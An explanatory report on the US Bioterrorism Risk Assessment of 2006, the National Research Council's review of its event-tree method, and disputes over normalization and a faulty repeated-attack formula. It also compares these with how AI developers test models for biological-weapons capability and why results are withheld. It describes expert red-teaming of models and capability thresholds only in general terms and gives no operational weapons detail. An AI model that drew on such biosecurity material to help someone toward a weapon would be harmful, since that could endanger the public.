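# Secret Biological Risk Assessments and Outside Review: The US Bioterrorism Risk Assessment and AI Capability Tests

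## What are these assessments, and why are they kept secret?

The Bioterrorism Risk Assessment is a classified study in which the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ranks biological agents (germs and toxins that could serve as weapons) by estimated risk. DHS completed the first one in January 2006 and planned a new one every two years. Later that year, a committee of outside scientists, which the National Research Council set up at DHS's request, began reviewing the method.

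Companies that build large AI models now produce another kind of secret biological assessment. Company staff and government institutes test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. They publish some of their findings and withhold the rest, partly because the details might help an attacker.

DHS estimated the danger of attacks on a whole country, while an AI test measures what a single product can do. Outsiders face much the same difficulty with both. Officials and companies base expensive and sometimes dangerous decisions on this work, but most people who could spot a mistake in it may not see all of it.

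### The Bioterrorism Risk Assessment

In the autumn of 2001, letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the United States, and federal spending on biodefence rose steeply. Experts never agreed on how much was enough. *Federal Efforts to Address the Threat of Bioterrorism* (Gottron and Shea, 2010), a report written for Congress, describes their disagreement. A commission created by Congress thought it more likely than not that terrorists would use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013, while a working group of scientists warned against letting "an exaggerated threat of bioterrorism" distort public health policy. People who thought the threat was small tended to conclude that the government was doing too much, and those who thought it was large wanted more. An agreed estimate of the risk would give them a shared basis for debate, but it is hard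 to produce because attacks are rare and terrorists can adapt to defences.

President George W. Bush ordered the assessments in Homeland Security Presidential Directive 10 (HSPD-10), which he approved in April 2004. The public version, the White House's *Biodefense for the 21st Century*, tasks DHS with a "continuous, formal process" of assessment to guide investment in research, development, planning and preparedness, and a periodic "net assessment", in which senior officials check how well biodefence policy is working and where gaps remain. Its passage on assessments gives no interval, but the Washington Times (2004) reported a risk assessment every two years and a net assessment every four. California Healthline's *Bush Administration Releases Unclassified Version of Bioterrorism Preparedness Directive* gave the same intervals and named some of the intended readers, including the Department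 of Defense, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the FBI.

The directive's specific instructions to departments are in a longer classified text, which officials withheld to avoid revealing US vulnerabilities, according to Government Executive's *Directive defines agency roles in battling bioterrorism* (2004).

DHS hired the Battelle Memorial Institute, a research contractor in Columbus, Ohio, to do the work. Battelle finished in nine months, and DHS sent the result to the White House on 31 January 2006 (Okutani 2007, *The U.S. Threat Assessment Process and Oversight for Biological Research at NBACC*). Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008), all five of whom had sat on the review committee, outline the contents in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*. The assessment covered 28 agents, 27 natural and one engineered. Dozens of biological weapons experts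 supplied probabilities for an event tree, a diagram of the steps of an attack with a probability for each outcome. Computer models estimated the casualties. DHS classified the report Secret and later declassified portions so that the committee could publish.

According to the National Research Council, DHS's government customers wanted agents sorted into priority groups so that they could find gaps in the country's defences and direct money towards them. A second presidential directive, the White House's *HSPD 18* of 2007, tied the development of vaccines and drugs to "current risk assessments".

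DHS writes two kinds of document with similar names. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, distinguishes them in *National Preparedness* (2011). A terrorism risk assessment, such as the Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, compares many agents. A material threat assessment estimates how many people an attacker could expose to a single agent, or one class of agents, in a plausible, severe scenario. DHS uses material threat assessments to decide which agents threaten national security. The Department of Health and Human Services then works out how many of the exposed people would fall ill or die, and which agents the country needs medical countermeasures for.

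The remaining use was preparedness, and DHS guidance called for risk information to inform response plans and spending. The department also used its biological assessments to confirm that BioWatch, a network of sensors meant to detect a biological attack on a major city, could generally pick up the agents that posed the greatest risk. By early 2012 DHS had spent at least $70 million on more than 20 chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear assessments, according to GAO's *Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Risk Assessments* (2012).

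### Biological capability evaluations

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. Biological evaluations test for knowledge and skills relevant to biological weapons. Most of them test large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn from enormous quantities of text and can answer technical questions. The worry is that a person with little training could get the kind of help from such a model that used to require an experienced colleague. Testers investigate this in four main ways.

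The cheapest kind of test is a question set, also called a benchmark, which tests knowledge on paper. Specialists write a fixed list of questions with agreed answers, for instance multiple-choice items on virology or a laboratory procedure with a mistake to find. Software puts the questions to the model and counts the correct answers, and testers often compare the score with human experts' scores. Anyone who has the questions can run them again on the next model, so question sets are good for tracking change over time.

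In expert red-teaming (named after military exercises in which a "red team" plays the enemy), specialists in biology or biosecurity spend hours or days asking the model for help with the stages of an imagined project and following up its answers as a determined user would. They judge whether the advice is correct and whether it goes beyond what a search engine would find. The results are expert judgements, so they depend a good deal on who the experts are and what they already know.

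Laboratory-task tests come closer to practical work. Testers may ask a model to design a DNA sequence, fix a failing procedure or operate scientific software. In other versions, a person carries out a safe laboratory procedure with the model's guidance. In July 2024, OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government weapons and research laboratory, announced a plan for such a test, in which experts and novices would do standard, harmless laboratory tasks.

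The most demanding form is the randomized uplift study. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with other resources such as the internet. The researchers recruit participants and divide them by lot into two groups. One group may use the internet only; the other may use the internet and the model. Everyone attempts the same tasks, and graders, who ideally do not know which group a participant was in, score the work. The estimate is then a subtraction:

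uplift = average score with the model − average score without it

In a hypothetical example, if the group with the model averaged 6 points out of 10 and the other group averaged 5, the estimated uplift would be one point. Random assignment means the groups differ in skill and motivation only by chance, so researchers can attribute a large enough gap to the model. OpenAI published an early study with this design in January 2024, with 50 biologists who held doctorates and 50 students.

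Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind run many of these tests on their own models, usually before release. The UK's AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and other government bodies test some models under agreements with the developers. Contractors and non-profit groups write questions, find experts or recruit participants. SecureBio, an American non-profit, helped build a widely used set of virology questions.

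Developers use the results to make decisions about release and safeguards. Several have defined capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they require themselves to have stronger protections. If the tests suggest that a model has reached a biological threshold, or if the developer cannot rule it out, the developer may filter the model's answers on dangerous topics, tighten security around the model's files, restrict who can use it or delay the launch. The same company normally sets the threshold, runs much of the testing and makes the decision. Afterwards it publishes a system card, also called a model report, which *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) describes as public documentation of the safety testing for a newly deployed model.

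### Four grounds for secrecy

People withhold parts of these assessments for four different reasons. The reason affects who makes the decision and what remedies an outsider has.

The Bioterrorism Risk Assessment was legally classified. In 2006, classification was governed by an executive order that President Clinton had signed in 1995 and President Bush had amended in 2003. President Obama replaced it with a similar order in 2009. The president and officials with delegated authority may classify information in listed categories, which include weapons of mass destruction and vulnerabilities to terrorism. Secret is the middle of three levels and applies to information whose release could reasonably be expected to cause "serious damage" to national security. A reader needs a security clearance, a signed non-disclosure agreement and a work-related need to know. Someone who breaks the rules can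 lose their clearance and job, and wilfully passing national defence information to someone not entitled to it carries up to ten years in prison.

Classification at least comes with a procedure for appeal. A reader with a security clearance can challenge the marking internally. Any member of the public can ask the agency to review a document for declassification and appeal a refusal to an interagency panel. They can also make a request under the Freedom of Information Act and then sue, although judges rarely overrule an agency on national security. The executive order also forbids officials to classify information to hide inefficiency or administrative error, but an outsider will find a violation hard to prove without seeing the document.

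DHS also controlled what the committee could publish. In its reply to the committee's draft, DHS (2008) explained that the technical staff who originated the material did the first security check, followed by security officials and senior leaders.

Okutani traces arguments over this kind of secrecy to the Second World War, when a committee of the National Academy of Sciences wrote the first US assessment of biological threats. In the 2000s, some experts argued that more openness would make the science more rigorous and reassure other countries that American work was defensive. Others replied that certain results were dangerous to publish whatever the benefits.

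An information hazard is a risk that arises when true information spreads and helps someone do harm. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea in a 2011 paper. AI developers cite it when they withhold details such as the exact tasks on which a model gave expert-level help. In most cases no law requires them to withhold these details, and the developer decides, sometimes after advice from a government or biosecurity specialists. A company that published too much would usually face criticism but not prosecution, unless the material was classified or fell under export controls. An outsider who thinks a company has withheld too much generally has nobody to appeal to. Government institutes are a partial exception. The UK's AI Security Institute is part of a government department, so people can request information from it under freedom-of-information law, subject to exemptions for national security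 and commercial interests.

Test-makers have a more mundane reason to keep their questions private. Language models learn from text collected on the internet, so if the questions and answers appear there, a later model may score well from memory, which would make the test useless. FutureHouse, a research non-profit in San Francisco, held back about a fifth of the questions when it released its LAB-Bench biology benchmark in 2024, so that it could check for this. Whoever owns the questions decides who gets them, and the only sanctions are those in the licence or contract. This reason justifies hiding the questions and answers, but not how many questions there were, who wrote them or how the graders marked the replies.

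Finally, commercial confidentiality protects a company's competitive position. A detailed account of a test can reveal the abilities of an unreleased model or the methods behind it. The company decides what to keep confidential and binds employees and contractors with non-disclosure agreements. Someone who breaks one risks a lawsuit, and deliberate theft of trade secrets is a federal crime in the United States. However, US law protects a person who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. Otherwise, an outsider has to wait for a court or a regulator to demand the material.

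A California law signed in September 2025 slightly limits developers' discretion. It requires large developers to publish certain safety documents. They may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must keep the full text for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe what kind of material they removed and why. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

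### Methodological review and partial disclosure

In a methodological review, reviewers check the formulas, inputs and assumptions behind an assessment's results. A biologist who sees only a ranked list of agents can say whether the order looks plausible, but a faulty calculation can produce a plausible order, and a surprising order may be right. Reviewers therefore need to know where each probability came from and how the analysts combined them.

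In 2006, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) commissioned a National Research Council committee to review the methods of the Bioterrorism Risk Assessment. It asked for advice on matters such as the treatment of uncertainty, the models of economic damage and the transparency of the method. DHS later posted the committee's report beside its own replies, on a page titled *DHS's Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report* (2008). A methodological reviewer of an AI test would ask how the testers chose their questions, which version of the model they used and what human score they compared the model's score with. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin and colleagues (2025), lists 28 criteria, in six categories, for reporting chemical and biological evaluations so that outside readers can judge their quality.

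Partial disclosure is any arrangement that shows some of the material to some people. HSPD-10, for example, has public and classified versions. GAO issued a classified report in October 2011 and a public version in January 2012, with the passages that DHS considered sensitive or classified removed. An agency can also admit cleared reviewers, who have government permission to read classified material, and let them publish what passes a security check. Sometimes the published part is a substitute for the real material. The National Research Council's *Description and Analysis of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment of 2006* uses a chart of invented data to show the public what the ranking of agents looked like.

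AI developers also restrict access to their assessments, but more by choosing who can read the details than by choosing which passages to release. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* notes that several developers already share many details of their evaluations with selected outside organisations, such as national AI safety institutes. It argues that they should also publish fuller reports so that a wider range of experts can suggest better methods.

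## How did the Bioterrorism Risk Assessment work, and what were its reviewers shown?

Battelle took the method for the 2006 assessment from nuclear engineering. Serious reactor accidents are too rare to estimate their frequency by counting. Engineers instead break an accident into steps, such as a burst pipe followed by a pump that fails to start, estimate the probability of each step and multiply the probabilities. They call this probabilistic risk assessment. DHS said it modeled the assessment on US Nuclear Regulatory Commission studies from the 1990s, according to *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, the chapter on the method in the National Research Council committee's final report.

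The other main public source is a set of slides, emails and memos that DHS (2008) attached to its reply to the committee. In slides from August 2006, Richard Denning of Battelle described the move from assessing reactor accidents to assessing bioterrorism as "in general straightforward". The committee later disagreed, mainly because terrorists, unlike reactor parts such as pumps, react to defences.

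### The event tree

The model divides an attack into 17 stages, starting with a group's decision to attack and ending with whether anyone detects it. Each stage has between two and 28 possible outcomes, and each outcome leads to the next stage. A scenario is one complete path through this tree of outcomes.

The table groups the stages into DHS's six phases. The last column shows the product of the numbers of possible outcomes at each stage in the phase.

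| Phase | Stages | Stages where defenders can stop or detect the attack | Maximum combinations of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial choices, including the agent | 4 | 0 | 8,064 |
| Acquisition | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Production | 6 | 1 | 216 |
| Transport and storage | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Attack | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Response | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Multiplying the figures in the last column gives just over a billion paths, too many to handle as one tree. Battelle therefore analysed the 28 agents separately. For each agent, it set the probability that attackers would choose it to 1 and the probability for all others to 0. It then combined the 28 results, using estimates of how likely attackers were to choose each agent. The model left out attacks with more than one agent.

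A billion paths divided among 28 agents is about 36 million per agent, which fits the figure of more than 35 million in Battelle's slides. The National Research Council gives a maximum of 350 million, apparently because its committee added an eighteenth stage with ten possible sizes of loss.

Most of these paths don't lead to a completed attack, because the authorities intervene or the combination of outcomes is impossible. In their slides on one agent, DHS's contractors narrowed the 35 million paths to 2.2 million in which nobody stops the attack, and then to 870,000 with a probability above zero. Yet the committee found that the largest tree in the finished classified report had 192,928 scenarios and one agent had only 1,184. Battelle may have counted differently in the two documents, or changed the model after the briefing.

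Attackers determine the outcome at 12 stages and defenders at the other five, but the tree doesn't model their choices as decisions. DHS treated an attacker's choice of target as a chance event and had experts estimate the probability of each option. In a decision tree, the analyst instead gives the attacker a goal and works out which choice serves it best. The committee considered this difference fundamental, and it became the central objection in the final report.

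### A small worked example

Suppose a process has two stages. Stage 1 ends in outcome A, with probability 0.7, or outcome B, with probability 0.3. Stage 2 ends in X or Y, and X has a probability of 0.2 after A and 0.5 after B. If Y happens, the process fails and there is no loss. If X happens, the loss is 10 units after A and 100 units after B. All the numbers are invented.

| Scenario | Probability | Loss | Probability × loss |
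|---|---|---|---|
| A, then X | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | 10 | 1.4 |
| A, then Y | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | 0 | 0 |
| B, then X | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 | 100 | 15 |
| B, then Y | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 16.4 |

The risk is 16.4 units, the average loss if the process ran many times. Almost all of it comes from one scenario. If the experts had put B at 0.1 and A at 0.9, the risk would fall to 6.8, so the result depends heavily on their estimate.

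The same arithmetic applies to the full model:

scenario probability = product of the probabilities of its outcomes, each given the outcomes before it

risk = sum, over all scenarios, of scenario probability × loss

Multiplying 17 factors instead of two gives very small products. According to the National Research Council, once an attacker has chosen an agent, a typical scenario might have a probability of about one in ten billion and cause tens of thousands of deaths or more. Such a scenario adds a few millionths of a death to the total. An agent's risk is the sum of thousands of these contributions, so nobody can check it by judging whether a few scenarios seem reasonable.

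### Where the probabilities came from

Each agent's tree needed at least 5,448 separate probabilities, because the odds at one stage often depend on earlier outcomes. Experts supplied most of them. The committee understood from the documentation that most of these experts worked for Battelle, although DHS planned to draw on a wider group later. DHS emphasised the role of intelligence analysts, who it said had considered terrorists' aims and decisions when giving their estimates.

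For the choice of agent, Battelle combined two judgements. Intelligence analysts roughly ranked how likely attackers were to choose each agent, mainly by how familiar the agent was. Battelle then made a more detailed assessment from the agents' characteristics and combined the two by formula:

selection probability = (analysts' estimate)^0.6 × (Battelle's estimate)^0.4

The exponents give the analysts rather more influence. A methodological reviewer needs to see choices like these, since a split of 0.5 and 0.5 would be just as easy to defend and could produce a different ranking. Denning's slides drew attention to other such choices, including an assumption that attackers choose a target before an agent.

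Experts gave a best estimate and a range. Battelle treated the ends of the range as the expert's 5th and 95th percentiles, with a one-in-20 chance that the true value lay below the range and the same chance that it lay above. It then fitted a curve to these figures.

For stages with more than two outcomes, Battelle had meant to ask experts a chain of yes-or-no questions, such as how likely A is and, if A does not happen, how likely B is. Experts found these hard to answer, so Battelle asked about all the outcomes together and converted the answers itself. If A, B and C have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, then the probability of B if A does not happen is 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 0.6. A computer can vary each yes-or-no probability independently, and the probabilities of the three outcomes will still add up to 1. DHS and its contractors described the procedure this way, but the committee later gave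 a different account.

Battelle built 500 versions of each agent's tree to carry the experts' uncertainty through to the result. For each version, the computer drew one value from every curve. In the worked example, one draw might give A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.4, which would raise the risk from 16.4 to 21.2 if everything else stayed the same. Battelle chose the values by Latin hypercube sampling, which divided each curve into 500 equally likely slices and took one value from each. A purely random draw of 500 values might miss the extremes.

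### Estimating the losses and ranking the agents

The event tree gave the probability of a scenario, and Battelle used separate models to estimate the deaths, illnesses and direct economic costs. The committee described the two parts as "loosely coupled" because the loss estimates used only some of the information in the tree.

Battelle could not produce a separate loss estimate for each of 35 million scenarios, so it built the estimates from components that each depended on only a few stages. Eleven of the 17 stages affected the losses. Even so, Battelle ended up with nearly 140,000 different loss distributions for a single agent. A loss distribution shows how likely each size of loss is if the scenario happens. Battelle simulated 1,000 values for each distribution and sorted the values into ranges.

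In the medical part of the model, Battelle simulated an epidemic for each of the six contagious agents, in which people move from susceptible to exposed to infectious, and then recover or die. For the other 22 agents, it estimated how long people would wait for treatment and how well treatment would work after that delay. DHS said the figures for infectious diseases came from more than 2,800 articles and that health experts across the government had checked them.

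Once these loss estimates were ready, the remaining calculation took a little over half an hour on a Windows computer, according to Battelle's slides. An outside group with permission to use the files could therefore have changed an assumption, rerun the tree and seen how the ranking changed, without needing much computing power.

The main result was a chart with one vertical line for each agent, marking the average number of expected deaths and the 5th and 95th percentiles. DHS showed these as normalized risk, each agent's share of the total, and left out the constant needed to convert the shares back into deaths. It also plotted risk curves, which show how often to expect an attack that kills at least a given number of people. The results described conditions from 2006 to 2010, averaged over a year and across the country.

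Separate calculations covered only attacks above a certain number of deaths, or estimated where research or better medicines would reduce the risk most. Battelle also scored the agents with a simpler method that did not use the event tree. DHS reported that the simpler method confirmed 75 to 80% of the priorities. This agreement is reassuring only to the extent that the two methods relied on different judgements.

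### What the committee saw, and when

The committee had 13 members, mostly university statisticians, risk analysts and public health experts. They first met in Washington on 28 and 29 August 2006. DHS had finished the assessment seven months earlier but did not issue the full classified report until 1 October, so the members had to learn the method from presentations.

Denning's talk on the first day was unclassified. According to his slides, they left out quantitative results because the topic was sensitive and the public could obtain the slides. They listed the outcomes at each stage without the experts' probabilities. Battelle staff also presented 87 slides on scenarios and losses. The committee members heard the results in a classified briefing on the second day. Some members then pursued questions directly. By 1 September, one of them, Stephen Pollock of the University of Michigan, was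 exchanging emails with one of the assessment's statisticians about how to express the shares of risk.

In early October, committee members visited Battelle in Columbus, Ohio, and told their hosts that a formula for repeated attacks had to be wrong. The two sides later argued about this and other alleged errors.

The committee's first publication, the National Research Council's *Interim Report on Methodological Improvements* (early 2007), was based "solely" on the August briefings because DHS's report had not been available in time. The committee still believed that the briefings had presented the method in adequate detail. It wrote that DHS's use of the method appeared mostly consistent with accepted practice in fields such as nuclear safety. It recommended that DHS state the long-term purpose of the assessment, model intelligent adversaries better and do more to help officials choose between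 defences. It also warned that the final report might modify these conclusions.

The interim report already showed one limit of learning a model from slides. The committee complained that speakers had used terms inconsistently, such as "likelihood" for "probability" and "risk" for "expected consequences", and asked for a standard vocabulary. It also asked for a mathematical description of the model, because the classified report did not define every variable or show how each input led to each output.

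DHS supplied these documents in stages during 2007. A draft vocabulary and description of the method is dated 2 February, a set of example calculations 26 February, a detailed analysis of a single scenario 27 March, and a new version of the vocabulary 14 April. The committee also met DHS from 8 to 10 February, when officials presented their plans for the 2008 assessment and answered questions about the 2006 one. In the spring DHS held several conference calls with the committee's chair, Gregory Parnell of the US Military Academy, and Gerald Brown of the Naval Postgraduate School. In May it answered two of their criticisms in writing.

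DHS staff were still writing definitions of the model's terms more than a year after the department sent the assessment to the White House, and they did so because outsiders had asked. In its reply to the draft, DHS wrote that it did not know whether Parnell and Brown had shared the spring exchanges with the other 11 members.

### The dispute over the full report

The committee's final verdict was much harsher than its interim one. It advised the government not to base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected the deficiencies. In its draft, the committee explained the change by saying it had received a copy of the full classified report "only after the issuance of its interim report".

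DHS disputed this. It said it had given the visitors to Columbus time to read the report on 3 October 2006. According to its security records, it sent copies to Parnell, Brown and the National Academies' headquarters in Washington on 16 October. The copies consisted of printed sections and a CD-ROM with almost 1,800 pages of appendices. DHS said the chair had the report at least three months before the interim report came out, and that he and the Academies' staff should have read it first.

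The committee last checked many of the interim report's web references on 1 November 2006, so it was still working on the text two weeks after DHS says it sent the copies. Members therefore had some time to read them, but not much for a large classified document that they could not simply take home, and the draft still had to go through peer review. DHS acknowledged that the interim report might already have been in "preproduction". Not all of DHS's dates are reliable, since its reply also places a discussion with the committee in April 2006, four months before the committee first met. Security records make the October delivery more credible.

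Both accounts could be partly true. Two members may have had copies in October while the committee as a whole saw the report only later. If so, the committee's explanation was fair about most of its members but misleading about its chair.

The date affects the committee's credibility more than its findings. If DHS is right, the committee could have raised its objections sooner and should not have blamed the delay on lack of access, but a mistaken formula would still be mistaken. DHS had a better argument about objections to things the committee had known since August 2006, such as the use of fixed probabilities for terrorists' choices, because the full report can hardly explain a change of mind about those.

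### What the committee still lacked

The committee had the full classified report but still lacked some information, and it listed the gaps in the National Research Council's published chapter. The report contained no complete mathematical model, and the committee had to piece together its understanding from the 2007 documents and conversations with DHS's analysts. It had no details of how Battelle had simulated the 1,000 values in each loss distribution, and it could not tell how Battelle had turned the experts' ranges into curves. Nobody had briefed it on the material threat assessments, DHS's studies of single agents, although it presumed that their results had fed into the 2006 model.

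DHS replied that much of this had been available to the committee. It said the mathematics of the loss models was in a section of the main report and in an appendix on the CD-ROM, and that it saw no sign in the draft that the committee had considered the appendices. The August slides, which are now public, partly support DHS. They show how Battelle multiplied the components of a loss and fitted curves to the experts' ranges, but they don't contain enough detail to repeat the calculation. Only someone with access to the appendices can tell whether they do.

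In a 2008 commentary, Parnell and colleagues, who were the committee's chair and four other members, wrote that the committee had "reviewed all of the details" in the 2006 assessment. That is hard to reconcile with the published chapter. They may have meant that the committee had read everything DHS gave it, but it cannot have reviewed the details it listed as missing that same year.

The National Research Council (2008) included an outsider's review of the 2006 assessment as an appendix, written by Alan Washburn of the Naval Postgraduate School. According to DHS, Washburn was the first to report several of the supposed errors, although he had attended no committee meetings and received no briefings. DHS gave this as a reason to doubt him, since he had missed the explanations. It is also a reason for fuller documentation, because a technically skilled reader should be able to follow a model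 without help from its builders.

### The security review

DHS received the committee's draft for a security check in January 2008. Its technical staff also had many objections unrelated to security, and DHS sent the Academies a 22-page technical rebuttal along with its security findings. In May, two outside analysts whom DHS had asked for help wrote to the Academies' president to defend the use of event trees for terrorism. The report came out on 26 September.

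An agency that checks a critical report for secrets has an opportunity to weaken the criticism, but the committee's main conclusion remained intact after the security review. The National Research Council disclosed in a footnote to the published version that the committee had made "a few revisions" after the review to statements that readers might misinterpret, but did not list the changes.

DHS's quotations from the draft suggest that the committee changed two passages before publication. The draft had claimed that DHS's documents gave no detail of how Battelle drew its 500 samples. DHS replied with a page number in the classified report, and the published chapter omits the claim. DHS had also complained that the draft closely followed an email from Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, without crediting him. The published report thanks Lipsitch for letting the committee paraphrase his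 remarks. In both cases DHS seems to have made the report more accurate. It could do so because its staff, unlike almost everyone else, could see both documents.

### The peer reviewers

The National Research Council sends its reports to independent experts before publication. Ten people reviewed the committee's draft, including Vicki Bier of the University of Wisconsin, Baruch Fischhoff of Carnegie Mellon University and Henry Willis of the RAND Corporation. John Garrick, a specialist in nuclear risk, oversaw the review. The reviewers did not see the final version before its release, which is normal for the National Academies.

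According to DHS, the reviewers of the committee's report could not read the Bioterrorism Risk Assessment either, because it was classified, and they probably never received DHS's answers from the spring of 2007. They would have had to rely on the committee's description of the model. DHS was defending its own work, but its point is fair. The reviewers could check the committee's algebra and judge whether its recommendations followed from the problems it described, but they could not tell whether the committee had misread the model.

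DHS's own outside experts were not in a much better position to judge the assessment. The two analysts who wrote to the Academies' president in May 2008 had asked seven specialists, including Bier, Willis and Garrick, about event trees and terrorism. The analysts acknowledged that the specialists were "not necessarily familiar" with the 2006 assessment and had answered in general terms.

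## Which errors did the reviewers find, and were they errors?

The committee told the government that mathematical mistakes had spoiled the results of the 2006 assessment. DHS staff searched the draft for these mistakes and, in the department's rebuttal, counted three passages that might describe one. DHS accepted one error, in a formula for repeated attacks, but said it had not changed the results. Most of the other disputes concerned modelling choices or whether the committee had understood what DHS did. Outsiders could not read the classified report, but both sides published enough formulas and correspondence for them to check some of the claims with a calculator.

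### Normalization

DHS's main chart showed only normalized risk, which is each agent's share of the total. The table below uses invented agents and risks to show what readers can't learn from shares alone. The unit of risk could be expected deaths per year.

| Agent | Risk | Share | Risk after a cut to one third | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 60% | 20 | 60% |
| B | 30 | 30% | 10 | 30% |
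| C | 10 | 10% | 3.3 | 10% |
| Total | 100 | 100% | 33.3 | 100% |

The assessment's normalized figures are each agent's share of the total risk, so they would not change if the risk from every agent fell by two thirds. The National Research Council made this point with a hypothetical breakthrough in which biological alarms became as cheap as smoke detectors and, with better sheltering and quarantine, reduced the expected harm from every agent threefold.

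Shares can also mislead when a measure works against only one agent. If a new vaccine cut A's risk from 60 to 20 and did not change the others, B's share would rise from 30% to 50%. An official comparing the two charts might think B had become more dangerous.

The committee complained that DHS had never disclosed the constant it divided its risk estimates by, and concluded that nobody could independently reproduce the results or check their accuracy. It also argued that officials have to manage the risk itself, and that shares of the total are no substitute for it. It saw no security benefit in the division, since DHS would have classified the results anyway, and guessed that somebody had wanted to make stark numbers look less alarming.

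DHS replied that it had explained the procedure twice, in the classified report and at the briefing on 29 August 2006. It quoted the report, which set the total risk to 1 or 100, expressed each agent's risk relative to that total, and gave "inherent uncertainties" as the reason. DHS also said its customers had asked for this. James Petro of the White House Homeland Security Council had told the committee he was satisfied with the product and found relative priorities useful. In February 2007 Jay Cohen, the DHS under secretary for science and technology, told the members that the White House and the department's own offices wanted relative risk.

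The quoted passage describes the procedure clearly, so the committee was wrong to write that the essential details were absent from all the documentation. It was right that the report omitted the constant, and DHS doesn't claim otherwise in its reply. But an analyst with the model and its inputs could reproduce the shares without the constant, by calculating the 28 risks, adding them up and dividing each by the total. The committee therefore overstated the problem when it claimed that nobody could reproduce any result. A reader of the report could not, however, check the absolute size of the estimates. With those figures, a reader could have compared a prediction of, say, thousands of deaths in an average year with the five deaths from the anthrax letters, and asked the analysts to explain the gap.

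Whether DHS should have normalized at all depends on what officials wanted to do with the results. Shares are enough for a ranking, and there is a serious argument for using them. The two analysts who wrote to the Academies' president in May 2008 pointed out, in a note that DHS published, that experts can more easily compare the likelihood of two kinds of attack than give the probability of either. If the experts had put every attack probability ten times too high, the absolute risks would be ten times too high, but the shares would still be correct.

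Shares are of little use without the total for deciding how much to spend on biodefence or whether a detector is worth its price. The presidential directive had asked for assessments to guide investment, so the committee had the stronger argument here. DHS could have met both needs by reporting the total with a wide range of uncertainty. DHS itself said that removing the normalization was a "push of a button" change.

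DHS also accused the committee of inconsistency, because one member, Stephen Pollock, had helped to improve the calculation he was now condemning. The emails that DHS released don't quite support this. Pollock had noticed that Battelle's figures were not true shares of the total risk. Suppose agent A has a risk of 10 in one of the model's 500 versions and 90 in another, while agent B has a risk of 10 in both. The totals are 20 and 100, which average 60. Battelle divided every figure by the average total, so A's risk in the second version came out as 90 ÷ 60, or 150% of the whole. Nancy McMillan, a Battelle statistician, proposed dividing by the total for the same version, which gives 90%. Pollock agreed that this was better, but said that whether the approach was "advisable or not" was "another issue". DHS adopted the new calculation for its 2008 assessment and was surprised when the committee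 still objected.

DHS also complained that the interim report had not listed normalization as a critical flaw. That is true, but the National Research Council had warned in a footnote to that report that normalization discarded the actual size of the risk and made most decisions about resources difficult. In the same footnote, the Council described normalization as dividing by the average risk across agents, but DHS divided by the total. With 28 agents, the two methods give values that differ by a factor of 28 but rank the agents in the same order.

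### The formula for repeated attacks

A group that succeeds once may attack again. One stage of the event tree covered this possibility, and the model then needed the average number of successful attacks before the authorities stopped the group.

Call the chance that each further attack succeeds x. The chance of exactly n further successes followed by a failure is xⁿ(1−x). Averaging n over all its possible values gives x/(1−x) further successes, and adding the first attack gives the correct formula:

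average number of attacks = 1 + x/(1−x) = 1/(1−x)

If each further attack has an even chance, for example, the average is two attacks in all.

The classified report gave 1 + x/(1+x)² instead. Committee members told Battelle in October 2006 that this had to be wrong. When x is 1, nobody stops the group and the number of attacks has no limit, but the formula gives 1.25. In March 2007 Battelle supplied a document with a different version, 1 + x/(1−x)², which is also wrong. The reviewers made a mistake too. The text they sent DHS that spring gave the value of the first formula at x = 1 as zero, which they corrected before publication.

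| x | Formula in the classified report | Replacement of March 2007 | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.22 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.56 | 1.23 | 3.89 | 2.27 |
| 0.64 | 1.24 | 5.94 | 2.78 |
| 0.9 | 1.25 | 91 | 10 |

The committee used the last row, where one formula is far too low and the other far too high, and described order-of-magnitude errors. The National Research Council added in the published chapter that it had picked 0.9 for illustration and was not claiming that the value occurred in any of DHS's scenarios. The spring text has no such caveat, so the committee may have added it after DHS's review.

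DHS had answered in May 2007 that the formula in the classified report was a typographical error and had not been used in any calculation. Battelle's program had used the March version, so the assessment had overstated the absolute risks.

This is believable because two mistakes would produce the formula in the report, which is otherwise hard to explain. Forgetting the factor (1−x) when working out the average gives x/(1−x)², and typing a plus sign for the minus sign then gives the report's formula. But the committee said it had also seen that formula in a presentation, and outsiders have no access to the program, so they have to rely on DHS's statement about which version it used.

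DHS also disclosed the average values of x in the assessment, 0.64 for agents produced in the United States and 0.56 for those produced abroad. At these values, the March formula overstates the number of attacks by a factor of 2.14 for US-produced agents and 1.71 for those produced abroad. The committee had found a real mistake, but in this assessment it roughly doubled the number of attacks rather than increasing it tenfold.

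DHS's main defence was that even the doubling made no difference. The results were each agent's share of the total risk, so an error that multiplies every agent's risk by the same number cancels out. That is correct only if x is the same for all agents. For example, a single attack with agent P might carry the same risk as one with agent Q, while the groups that use P have an x of 0.9 and those that use Q have an x of 0.5.

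| Formula | Multiplier for P | Multiplier for Q | P's share | Q's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10 | 2 | 83% | 17% |
| In the classified report | 1.25 | 1.22 | 51% | 49% |
| Replacement of March 2007 | 91 | 3 | 97% | 3% |

The formula in the classified report makes two very different risks look nearly equal, and the March version exaggerates the difference between them. Normalization doesn't correct either problem.

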